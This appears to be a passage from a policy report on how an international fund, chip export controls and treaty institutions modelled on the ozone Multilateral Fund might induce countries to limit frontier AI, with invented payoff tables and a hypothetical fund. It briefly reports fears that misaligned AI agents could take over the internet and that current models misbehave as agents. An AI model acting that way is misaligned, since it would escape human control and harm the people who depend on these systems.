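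Careful administration is not enough either, since KEDO tracked its oil closely and still had to borrow to buy it. The Adaptation Fund went unfilled even though the sums involved were small. A proven technology can achieve little when the politics fail and the recipient lacks the infrastructure to use it, as happened with the Korean reactors.

The size of the bill may still matter, because none of these cases involved very large grants that arrived in full and on time. The $100 billion goal relied heavily on loans, and the uranium deal was a purchase. A promise of grants may therefore have to be cheap to be kept, although there are too few cases here to prove it.

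American support matters most when other donors cannot replace the money. Oil deliveries to North Korea depended heavily on funding from Congress and suffered when that funding was too low. The Green Climate Fund lost a large American pledge but kept operating because other donors paid. American support alone would not have been enough for the Adaptation Fund, because Britain, France and several other rich countries also pledged nothing in 2026.

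The comparison also suggests a factor beyond the six: a formula that gives each country a share of an agreed total. The Multilateral Fund and the IAEA both use one, and both collect most of the money. The Adaptation Fund and the $100 billion goal had no such formula and fell short. Assigning shares makes an unpaid share visible and stops each donor from waiting to see what the others will offer. However, a formula cannot force a government to pay, and governments may accept one only when the total is small.

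### What donors gained from each payment

Donors may simply pay when they get something valuable in return. The programme to dismantle Soviet weapons fits this explanation well. When the United States paid to destroy a missile built to reach its territory, much of the benefit went to Americans. The uranium purchase gave the United States the same kind of security, as well as fuel it could sell.

An ozone payment gives a donor a smaller share of the benefit. Suppose, using invented figures, that a country suffers 5% of the world's harm from ozone loss and pays $10 million for cuts that save the world $100 million. The country itself saves $5 million, so it loses money even though the world gains. If ten similar donors each pay $10 million for equally valuable cuts, each saves $50 million. Every donor then gains from the joint effort, but each would gain more if only the other nine paid.

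Climate finance broadly follows the same pattern. Cutting emissions in a developing country benefits the donor slightly, whereas protecting that country's coast mostly benefits the people who live there. The Paris Agreement calls for a balance between mitigation and adaptation, but adaptation has received only about a third of climate finance in recent years, according to Carbon Brief's *Why COP30's tripling adaptation finance target is less ambitious than it seems*. Donors' own interests could explain this, but so could the greater use of loans, because sea walls, unlike solar farms, usually earn no money to repay them.

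The North Korean case fits less well. The United States had a great deal to gain from a halt to North Korea's plutonium production, yet Congress struggled to fund the oil. Its members disagreed about whether the bargain would work, and so about what the payments bought. South Korea and Japan, which faced the most direct threat, promised far more money than the United States did. South Korea's share also supported its own nuclear industry, since its national power company won the contract to build the reactors.

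IAEA members pay most of their shares of a programme that funds projects such as cancer clinics abroad, even though these offer donors little direct benefit. Donors may pay because they think the programme helps keep other countries in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But the bill is also small and each country's share is known, so the payments are not evidence that donors weigh their gain from each project.

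## Costs, substitutes, industry and leverage in frontier AI

Donors gain more from paying a country that could otherwise do serious harm. In 1990 India and China were poor enough to want help and large enough to undo the ozone treaty by staying out. Few countries are in that position in frontier AI. The governments whose restraint matters most are powerful rivals, and most of those that might change their policies for a modest grant are far from building a frontier system.

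### Who would need an inducement

| Group | Examples | What it could offer | What might persuade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival developers | United States, China | Limits on its most advanced systems | Proof that the other side is also holding back |
| Possible later builders or hosts | United Arab Emirates, India | Control over new data centres | Chips, investment, a say in the rules |
| States that mainly want access | Most developing countries | Support for the rules, help against smuggling | Money, training, use of models |

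Payments offer little to the United States and China, because each cares how its systems compare with the other's. Suppose, using made-up figures, that a lead over the rival is worth $500 billion and falling behind costs $500 billion. Developing new systems brings a country $100 billion in ordinary economic benefits, but the danger from those systems costs each country $300 billion if either one continues.

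| A country's own result ($ billion) | Rival stops | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| Country stops | 0 | −800 |
| Country continues | 300 | −200 |

Both countries are better off if both stop than if both continue, but each does better by continuing, whatever the other does. To make stopping worthwhile, a payment would have to exceed $300 billion if the rival also stops and $600 billion if it doesn't. A reliable way to check on the rival, and to resume if it cheats, would do more to encourage stopping than any realistic grant. Wolf (2026), in *Why the world must agree to regulate AI*, proposes a "technological disarmament pact" between the two countries, which he thinks would make everyone feel more secure.

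This bargain works only if both governments believe in the danger. If they think the risk is zero, continuing is worth 100 to each and they have nothing to negotiate. President Trump was still calling fears about AI a "hoax" in September 2026, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026). That month he told the UN that the United States "rejects" global attempts to regulate AI and would keep its lead over China, but his administration also agreed with China to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

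A freeze at current levels would also preserve the American lead. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib (2026) argue that China won't accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They want the United States to threaten to throttle China's progress unless China agrees to limits on both countries. A concession like the ozone treaty's grace period would let China narrow the gap, which many American supporters of a slowdown want to prevent.

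Countries that could later host frontier AI may not need money either. The United Arab Emirates can pay for data centres but needs American permission to import the best chips. The Carnegie Endowment (May 2025) recommended using chips as leverage and sorting countries into tiers, with better treatment for partners such as India, Israel and Poland. Offering chips can backfire, because a country that receives enough of them may become able to build the systems the agreement is meant to limit. One safeguard is for foreign companies to keep control of the chips. According to CEPA, a think tank, American officials said that American cloud companies would own and operate most of the computing power at a planned campus in the Emirates.

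Money could matter most to countries that mainly want to use AI. World leaders at the UN in September 2026 called for help in building countries' AI capacity as well as for a slower race, according to *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026), from the campaign group Future of Life Institute. Countries that mainly want to use AI have little frontier development to give up today, but their cooperation would help stop smugglers from moving chips through them, and it could become more valuable if frontier systems get cheaper to build.

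### What an AI fund could afford

AI inducements range in cost from about as much as the Multilateral Fund to hundreds of times more. The table compares several with the Fund's $695 million budget for 2027–2029. It assumes a one-gigawatt data centre costs about $50 billion, including chips, in line with industry estimates. It also assumes subscription prices close to what companies have charged for their most expensive and cheapest personal plans.

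| Inducement | Cost ($ billion) | Multiple of the Fund's budget |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced access for 100,000 researchers and officials, three years at $200 a month each | 0.72 | 1 |
| Basic access for 100 million people, three years at $5 a month each | 18 | 26 |
| One-gigawatt data centre | 50 | 72 |
| Five-gigawatt campus | 250 | 360 |

The campus in the Emirates has a planned capacity of five gigawatts, enough for 2.5 million of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The Fund's entire three-year budget would pay for about 14 megawatts, or 0.3% of that capacity. Even if data centres cost half as much as the table assumes, a fund of this size couldn't give a country its own frontier computing.

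It could pay for access for a limited group, such as hospital researchers or the staff of a national AI office. But $200 a month buys only one person's use of a model. A government that wanted to run thousands of AI agents around the clock would need much more, and its needs would grow as agents became more useful.

The bill would also probably keep recurring, whereas donors could expect the one for CFCs to end. A factory that had changed its equipment rarely needed a second grant for the same chemical, but AI chips become outdated within a few years. If a $50 billion data centre lasts five years, replacing it costs an average of $10 billion a year, or about 43 times the Fund's average yearly budget for 2027–2029. Access to a model loses its value even sooner, because last year's model may be a poor substitute for the one that other countries are using now.

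Paying countries not to build would be even harder to budget for, because nobody can reliably estimate the profits from an AI system that doesn't exist. A government could also announce a data centre mainly to collect money for cancelling it. The Fund faced a milder form of this problem and refused to pay for closing plants built after mid-1995.

A time limit on AI restrictions could contain the cost to donors. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risks. Donors could cap payments for a two-year delay, but this would be much harder if the restrictions lasted until everyone agreed that the technology was safe.

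### What could replace a frontier system

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), a proposal to put the most advanced AI research under one international body, cites the move from CFCs to "safer HFC technology" as a precedent. The comparison is less reassuring because the ozone treaty now also restricts HFCs. But the proposal usefully points out that most AI development could continue under a ban on the most advanced models, so countries would have substitutes rather than having to give up AI altogether.

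Narrower models are the closest equivalent to a replacement chemical. A country that agreed not to train a frontier system could still build a narrow model to read medical scans or predict crop diseases. For some of these jobs, a specialised model may be better and cheaper than a frontier system, but it would not replace a system that can do thousands of tasks, including improving other AI systems. Some narrow models are also dangerous, such as one that is very good at finding security flaws.

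Supervised access would replace more. The developer keeps the model on its own servers, lets customers use it over the internet, and can block dangerous requests. A hospital might lose little by renting a model instead of owning one, but a government would worry more about being cut off. In June 2026 the American government took Anthropic's best models off the market for 20 days and then restricted OpenAI's, according to Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI*, a technology newsletter. A country that had given up its own system in return for access would have had no control over that decision. It would also have to trust a foreign company with its officials' questions and documents.

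Joint safety research could give countries knowledge, training and a share of the prestige. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, describes several joint laboratories that researchers have suggested. Amodei argues that such laboratories would now have plenty to study, because current models can act as agents and misbehave in ways that earlier ones could not. But a laboratory that studies risks does not give its members a product to sell. If it also developed frontier models, its members would have to agree on who could use them.

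None of these options replaces military advantage. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told The Wire China (2025) that frontier AI would bring "strategic, military, and intelligence advantages that America should never surrender". An army won't plan operations on a rival's servers, and it has no use for a medical model. Giving up CFCs didn't put a country at a military disadvantage to a neighbour that kept them. With AI, the nearest thing to a substitute is an equal limit on the rival, which neither side can buy from a supplier.

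### What the companies asked for

The heads of the leading AI companies called for restraint in 2026, but mostly through voluntary standards or national laws rather than a binding international limit. Amodei's September essay proposed three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators access similar to that of employees. Companies in democracies would then coordinate on safety standards and the rate of progress, with government support. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible". Anthropic committed only to the first step.

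According to Parekh, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed with Amodei the same day. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, had already opposed slowing down. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) reported that OpenAI had just called racing "at all costs" absurd. OpenAI then urged the United States to lead work on global technical standards, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Calls For US To Take Lead in Global Efforts* (2026).

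The agreement that followed was much weaker than a treaty. In late September, six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" (Basu 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

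The companies' proposals became more specific in November. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, asked for American legislation to require risk assessments and limit how fast AI can improve itself. On the same day, OpenAI's leaders called for limits on how far AI can surpass people, with proof of safeguards before each increase, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than lose human control of the future, and that every frontier company should make the same commitment (Faisal 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). But they addressed the proposal to other AI companies, so it would not bind anyone unless governments turned it into law.

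Amodei came closest to endorsing a binding international limit, but his conditions are hard to meet. In his November essay he called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". A week later he said he would support one as part of a verifiable freeze that included China (Betz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*). He doubted that such an agreement would last and preferred measures such as national regulation and export controls (EconoTimes, 2026, *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers*).

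The companies' actions are better evidence than their statements, but that evidence is mixed. Anthropic and OpenAI both released new models within about a week of their September calls for a slower pace. Anthropic later delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and introduced a 14-day wait before using a new model to help improve future ones (Landymore 2026, *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). These delays are short but could cost Anthropic sales.

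### Who would profit from uniform rules

A company that slows down alone may lose customers to one that doesn't, so a cautious company can gain from a rule that binds everyone. Amodei says that coordination would let developers do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". American chemical producers preferred international limits on CFCs for a similar reason.

Uniform rules could even make existing models more profitable. For example, a company might spend $10 billion on a model that brings in $15 billion a year until a rival releases a better one. If that happens after 12 months, the company makes a profit of $5 billion. If a shared rule delays every new model by six months, the model brings in $22.5 billion and the profit rises to $12.5 billion. The gain would be smaller if customers were waiting for better models before they spent more, or if developers outside the agreement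 caught up.

DuPont could expect a CFC ban to create customers for its substitutes, but a limit on frontier AI wouldn't require anyone to buy a replacement. The nearest equivalent to that demand would come from a fund that bought model access for developing countries. Leading AI developers would have good reason to lobby for such a fund, much as DuPont reportedly lobbied for the Multilateral Fund in 1990. Donor countries would need to check that they weren't just subsidising their own companies.

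Chip companies have less to gain, because slower development would probably reduce demand for chips. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, writes that Amodei and Huang have disagreed all year about China and open-source models. Each man's position matches his company's interests. Nvidia wants to sell chips in China. An opinion article in The Washington Times accused some American AI companies of lobbying against those sales because they fear Chinese competition. That gives China a reason to distrust Amodei's security argument, even if the argument is right.

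### Chips in place of a trade ban

Control of chips could give an AI agreement a stronger threat than the ozone treaty had. India and China could make their own CFCs, but very few companies can make the most advanced AI chips, so a handful of governments could cut most of the world off from them. Nvidia designs many of these chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and TSMC depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. South Korean and American companies supply most of the fast memory.

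The number of members would matter less than it did for ozone. A chip ban could be nearly as strong with five members as with 100, if they were the right five. Other countries would mainly help enforce the ban by watching for smuggled chips and for outsiders renting computing power over the internet. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests the major powers could start by tracking the location of all AI chips, which would make a secret data centre much less likely.

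American policy has weakened the threat. The Trump administration banned sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later. In between, China restricted exports of minerals and magnets that American factories need, according to The Japan Times (2025). That December, Trump agreed to let companies sell more powerful chips to China in return for 25% of the revenue (FDD's *Rolling Back Export Controls, U.S. Offers China Powerful AI Chips*, 2025). A country that can get chips through a trade deal has less reason to accept limits on AI to get them.

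These sales could still give the United States leverage if it released the chips slowly. In December 2025 the Carnegie Endowment (2025) argued that selling limited numbers of Nvidia's H200 chips and using each shipment as leverage would have much less dramatic effects than selling millions. This would resemble the Fund's conditional instalments. McGuire, a security expert who opposed one proposed deal, estimated that it would triple the computing power China added in the following year, according to AlterNet's *Trump chip deal with China 'a complete own goal'*.

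The leverage also depends on China wanting the chips. In September 2025 the Chinese internet regulator again told companies not to buy from Nvidia, according to ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans*. Later, on guidance from Beijing, Chinese companies held back from completing the purchases that Washington had approved. Meanwhile, Huawei was working with the Chinese chipmaker SMIC on its own AI processors (Fortune 2025). The Asia Society describes a continuing dispute over whether broad controls protect American security or speed up China's efforts to supply itself. Both may be true, since controls can slow China for several years while giving it a strong reason to become self-sufficient.

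A ban would take time to hurt because chips that a country already owns keep working. It also can't stop knowledge from spreading, because developers can copy some of a model's abilities by training another model on its answers (distillation), and anyone can download an open model.

Export controls also can't make the United States keep its own promises, because the United States decides whether to impose them on others. In September, Amodei asked Washington to withhold powerful chips and chipmaking equipment from China as part of his plan for pacing AI. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry reacted angrily. China could also retaliate by withholding minerals. The Netherlands and Taiwan could in theory withhold equipment or chips, but both rely heavily on American support.

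Market access could put pressure on American companies too. The review of treaty proposals describes a plan by Trager and others that would require certified states to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. If the European Union took part, an American company might lose European customers because the United States had refused to join. This would resemble the ozone treaty's trade rules more closely than chip controls do, but European governments would have to accept losing access to some of the best models.

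### Two readings of the ozone precedent

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) attributes the Montreal Protocol's success to scientific consensus, available alternatives and economic help for developing countries, and suggests similar arrangements for AI. The treaty itself encouraged companies to develop many of those alternatives, so optimists could argue that limits on frontier AI might likewise push companies to invest in safer systems that they now neglect.

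The same work also gives reasons for scepticism, because AI develops faster, involves more varied groups and has more immediate effects on competition. Chemists in the 1980s also had a clearer task. They needed a gas that cooled a refrigerator without destroying ozone, and those two properties could be separated. Much of the danger of a frontier system comes from the same general ability that makes it useful to a scientist or an army, so researchers may not be able to remove the danger and keep the usefulness.

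The speed of AI development may be the hardest difference to overcome. The ozone treaty was able to give developing countries more than a decade before their first CFC limit. Leicht and Singer (2026) write in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* that most institutions, including governments, can't keep up with AI. In September 2026, Amodei feared that a swarm of misaligned AI agents could be capable of taking over the internet within six to 12 months.

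## Rules an AI agreement could copy

The talks that created the Fund took a year, so governments that feared a disaster within months would have good reason to copy rules that already work. Some of the Fund's rules, such as its fixed scale of contributions, would need little change for AI. The double majority would be harder to copy because it separates countries that pay from countries that receive help, while the most dangerous disagreement in AI is between the United States and China, which could both afford to pay.

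### What current proposals offer

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop anyone from building AI that could destroy humanity. Members could not train a model with more than 10²⁴ computing operations. They would have to let inspectors into any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. In return, members could keep buying and running AI chips, which countries outside the treaty would normally be unable to import.

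The draft includes something like the ozone treaty's trade ban but not its grants. An Executive Council would set policy and adopt the budget, and its members would split the coalition's regular costs on a scale they set themselves. At first the council's only members would be the United States and China, each with a veto. The council could also amend the treaty without the other parties' consent, whereas an ozone amendment binds only the countries that ratify it.

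The UN's plan does almost the reverse, offering money without asking for restraint. *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building*, a July 2025 report by Secretary-General António Guterres, outlined a Global Fund for AI that would start with $1–3 billion. It would help countries with little AI capacity acquire basic skills, computing power, data and models. Governments and foundations would contribute voluntarily, and technology companies could donate 0.01–0.05% of the value of their transactions.

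Some grants would depend on results, but these would be things like trained staff or a working computing centre. The report ranks countries in five tiers, with those that train their own large models at the top, and the fund would concentrate on the bottom two. Even so, a treaty that limited frontier AI would have to stop countries from reaching the top tier.

The Global AI Fund was still a plan in late 2026. Guterres set a target of $3 billion in February, according to Global Issues' *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund* (2026). That is about three times the Multilateral Fund's largest three-year budget, the $965 million for 2024–2026, much of which was carryover. He announced the fund in Geneva in July, but later that month he was still promising to present recommendations for it soon, Eastleigh Voice's *UN chief António Guterres calls for Global AI Fund* reported. Guterres is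 stepping down, and in November *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) described building on his initiatives as a key task for the next Secretary-General.

| Feature of the Multilateral Fund | Draft by Scher and colleagues | UN plan for a Global Fund for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Secretariat of its own | Yes, a technical body | An outside administrator could run it |
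| Evenly split board | No, only the United States and China at first | Donors, UN bodies and recipients, with no fixed split |
| Double majority | No, council members must all agree | No |
| Expert estimate of needs | No | Experts review proposals but do not set the budget |
| Fixed contribution scale | Yes, for council members | No |
| Payment in verified tranches | No grants, but inspectors check how members use chips | Yes, for building capacity |
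| Duties conditional on help | No | No duty to limit AI |

Other proposals combine benefits with limits. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) suggested giving countries access to safe AI if they accepted stricter regulation or limits on military use. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, compare three things that leading countries could share: the resources for developing AI, access to finished systems, and the profits. They think countries could receive these benefits in return for joining a safety agreement. This is the Fund's basic bargain, but the report surveys options and does not settle on a single board or budget.

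*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) proposes running development funds through the UN, the World Bank and regional banks, and cites the Global Environment Facility (GEF) as a model. The GEF is an awkward model for reliable payment, since the United States was behind on its contributions to the GEF in the 1990s while it was paying the Multilateral Fund.

### Who would sit on each side of the board

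The ozone treaty could divide its members fairly easily into donors and developing countries, but an AI agreement could not divide the United States and China in a similar way. Both build frontier systems, and neither would accept a limit that the other could impose on it.

Suppose the countries developing AI held seven seats on the board and all other countries shared another seven. The United States and three allies could supply the developers' majority. With six votes from the other group, they would have the ten needed to pass a limit over China's objection. Grouping countries by their ties to Washington or Beijing would protect the United States and China from each other, but would force every other country to choose a side.

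An AI agreement would do better to separate decisions about limits from decisions about spending. Limits on AI could require agreement from both the United States and China, as Scher and colleagues propose, and from most other members. A board divided equally between contributors and recipients could decide how to spend the money, using the Fund's double majority. Neither the United States nor China could veto a grant alone, and recipients could not use their votes on grants to loosen a limit.

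China might still ask to be a recipient. It counts as a developing country under the ozone treaty and had received a third of the Fund's money by 2009. An AI agreement could prevent this by classifying a country as a contributor if its companies had trained a model above a certain size. The agreement would also need an income test, or the United Arab Emirates might qualify for grants.

The United States may refuse to join either body. In September 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The United States might more readily accept a board that only spent money than one that also set limits.

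The Fund's separate secretariat is the simplest feature to copy, although an AI secretariat would need more power. The Fund's staff review projects for a committee that usually meets twice a year. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the head of the technical body could change a computing limit at once if waiting would be a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

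### What the money would pay for

Incremental cost would be a poor basis for most AI grants, because nobody can reliably value a frontier system that a country might have built.

An AI fund could still pay the actual costs of obeying the agreement, such as customs officers to check chip shipments and meters to record a data centre's power use. Its secretariat could compare these costs with suppliers' prices, as the Multilateral Fund's does. Access to AI would be a reward for joining, and a formula could set its value at a certain amount per person, higher for poorer countries. A government would then gain nothing by announcing a data centre just to collect money for cancelling it.

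The UN report takes a similar approach. It expects every country to need a minimum capacity of roughly the same scale, at least in the early stages. It counts 92 countries as vulnerable because they are very poor, landlocked or small islands. If the fund divided $1–3 billion equally among them, each would get about $11–33 million. That could pay for training and a small computing centre, but not for anything close to a frontier system.

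Independent experts could estimate the total funding needed, as TEAP does for ozone. They would probably have to revise their figures every year rather than every three, because AI changes quickly. The UN already has a scientific panel on AI, but its preliminary report, published in July 2026, covered the technology's risks and opportunities, so costing countries' needs would be a new job for the panel.

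### Access that a donor can withdraw

Donors could deliver the help as chips or as supervised access to models that run elsewhere. Access is safer for the donor because a provider can cut it off almost at once, whereas a country that has received chips can keep using them after it breaks the agreement.

Scher and colleagues propose to reduce this risk by having chips monitored constantly. A country would have to turn off any chips whose use inspectors could not verify, and it could lose its chips if it broke the rules. The draft also allows for chips that the council can disable remotely. But Scher and colleagues expect that chip controls able to resist a capable government will take two to five years to develop. Until then, inspectors would have to work on site, and the host country could expel them, as North Korea expelled nuclear inspectors.

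Chip-making machines are an even bigger risk than chips, because a country with the machines could keep making chips long after leaving the agreement. The draft would therefore let members trade chips fairly freely but require the whole council to approve each sale of a machine.

Recipients will find it hard to rely on a benefit that can easily be withdrawn. Dennis and colleagues warn that a leading country could break its promise and leave recipients more dependent than before. It could also threaten withdrawal to force them into policies they don't want. The American government showed in June 2026 that it was willing to take leading models off the market. Donors to the Multilateral Fund had no such power over a factory once it had installed its new machines.

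An AI fund could reduce recipients' risk by buying access from both American and Chinese companies and paying a year in advance. It could also require that only the board may suspend a country. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) recommends contracts and technical standards that let users move their work to another provider. An open model would give recipients even more independence, but nobody can supervise or recall a model that anyone can download, so it would be suitable only where members agreed that it was safe.

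Supervised access is better for the most capable systems, as long as no single government can turn it off. Local hardware makes more sense for smaller models that use sensitive data, such as a country's health records.

### Whether sharing would speed up the race

Sharing computing power could speed up the development that the agreement is meant to limit. Dennis and colleagues cite research suggesting that sharing technology can make a race more intense. If the help narrows a lagging country's gap with the leader, that country has a better chance of winning and may enter a race it would otherwise have stayed out of.

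Even a modest gift of chips could break a treaty. According to Scher and colleagues, 16 H100s would take about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, the limit in their draft treaty. At the 2025 price, a $5 million grant would buy 160 of these chips, which could do the same work in 73 days. The resulting model would be well behind the frontier. But they cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year, so the same chips could produce better models over time.

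Donors can answer this objection by sharing the use of AI without sharing the means to develop it. If the fund does supply chips, it can connect them with slow network links. Chips must exchange far more data to train a large model than to answer questions with one, so slow links can make training impractical while still allowing the chips to answer questions. A country that is sure of good access to AI also has less reason to start a risky project of its own.

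This answer is less convincing now than it was in 2025. Scher and colleagues wrote that year that the models then available did not obviously seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence, and that monitoring would become harder as models improved. Anthropic's 14-day wait before using new models in its own research suggests that the problem is already real. Providers would have to watch for users doing AI research and block the dangerous kinds.

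The objection applies most strongly to sharing with a close rival that already has skilled engineers and large data centres, and much less to giving a poor country supervised access for its schools and clinics.

### An invented fund at work

The fund in this example is invented, but its computing limits come from the draft by Scher and colleagues. It has a three-year budget of $3 billion and 35 recipients, each with 20 million people. Each recipient gets $48 million for access to AI, or 80 cents per person per year, and $12 million for compliance. Together, the recipients get $2.1 billion. Training programmes cost $300 million, and the secretariat and its inspectors another $300 million. The remaining $300 million is a reserve.

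| Contributor | Share | Owed over three years ($ million) | Paid if the United States stops after one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 30% | 900 | 300 |
| European Union members | 25% | 750 | 750 |
| China | 20% | 600 | 600 |
| Japan | 10% | 300 | 300 |
| Others | 15% | 450 | 450 |
| **Total** | **100%** | **3,000** | **2,400** |

One recipient, Country R, has 160 H100 chips in a national computing centre. It promises not to train any model with more than 10²⁴ operations and to get inspectors' approval for any training run above 10²². In return, it will receive $60 million in three yearly payments of $20 million.

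The board has seven contributors and seven recipients and votes by the Fund's rules. The United States, Japan and one other contributor oppose the plan because smugglers have moved chips through Country R. The other 11 members, including four of the seven contributors, support it, so it passes. It would fail if one more contributor opposed it.

Before the second tranche, inspectors check the chips' serial numbers against a register. They compare the centre's electricity use with its records and rerun some of the declared jobs to see whether the results match. If Country R passes, the secretariat releases the $20 million without another vote. The Fund's committee decides on each tranche, but in an AI agreement that rule could let a rival hold up a payment to win an unrelated argument.

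#### If the largest donor stops paying

Suppose the United States pays $300 million in the first year and then stops. The fund has promised to spend $2.7 billion, not counting the reserve, but will now receive only $2.4 billion. The other contributors could cover the gap by paying 21% more in the second and third years. If they refuse, the fund has to cut its spending in those years by 17%.

Losing American suppliers could be worse than losing American money. If American companies provided half of Country R's access and their government told them to stop, Country R would lose that half even if other contributors replaced all the American money.

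Legally binding pledges would make it harder for a donor to stop paying. The UN report describes a vaccine programme whose donors made such pledges for 10–20 years. The World Bank sold bonds backed by those pledges, so the programme got much of the money at once. An AI fund could do the same, but its donors might still be paying for chips a decade after the chips became useless.

Country R would want the right to stop complying if its money stopped. The ozone treaty gives a country in that position temporary protection from the non-compliance procedure. An AI agreement could not safely let a country train a dangerous model just because a donor paid late. It could instead suspend the administrative duties the grant was funding but keep the limit on training. This would leave Country R with less leverage over donors, which is another reason to pay for its access in advance.

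#### If a recipient breaks its limit

Now suppose the donors pay but Country R secretly uses all 160 chips to train a model for 80 days. The training run passes 10²² operations within 18 hours and the 10²⁴ limit on day 73, and ends about 10% over the limit. The draft by Scher and colleagues requires countries to update their chip registers at least every 90 days, but the register would show nothing wrong because the chips have not moved. Inspectors monitoring the centre's power and network traffic could notice the training on the first day.

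The secretariat withholds the next $20 million, and Country R has to turn off its chips. The board can also suspend Country R's access to advanced models, but this takes at least four recipients' votes, so the contributors cannot do it alone. Country R could get its funding restored by deleting the model and accepting stricter monitoring.

However, the inspectors could never be certain that Country R had not kept a copy. A country that uses too much CFC in one year does limited damage and can use less the next, but a single unapproved model could do lasting harm if it were dangerous enough.

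Losing $20 million would also matter little to a rich country with large data centres. A cluster of 16,000 H100s could reach the same limit in about 18 hours, long before the next tranche was due. For such countries, an agreement would have to rely on approving training before it starts and controlling the supply of chips.
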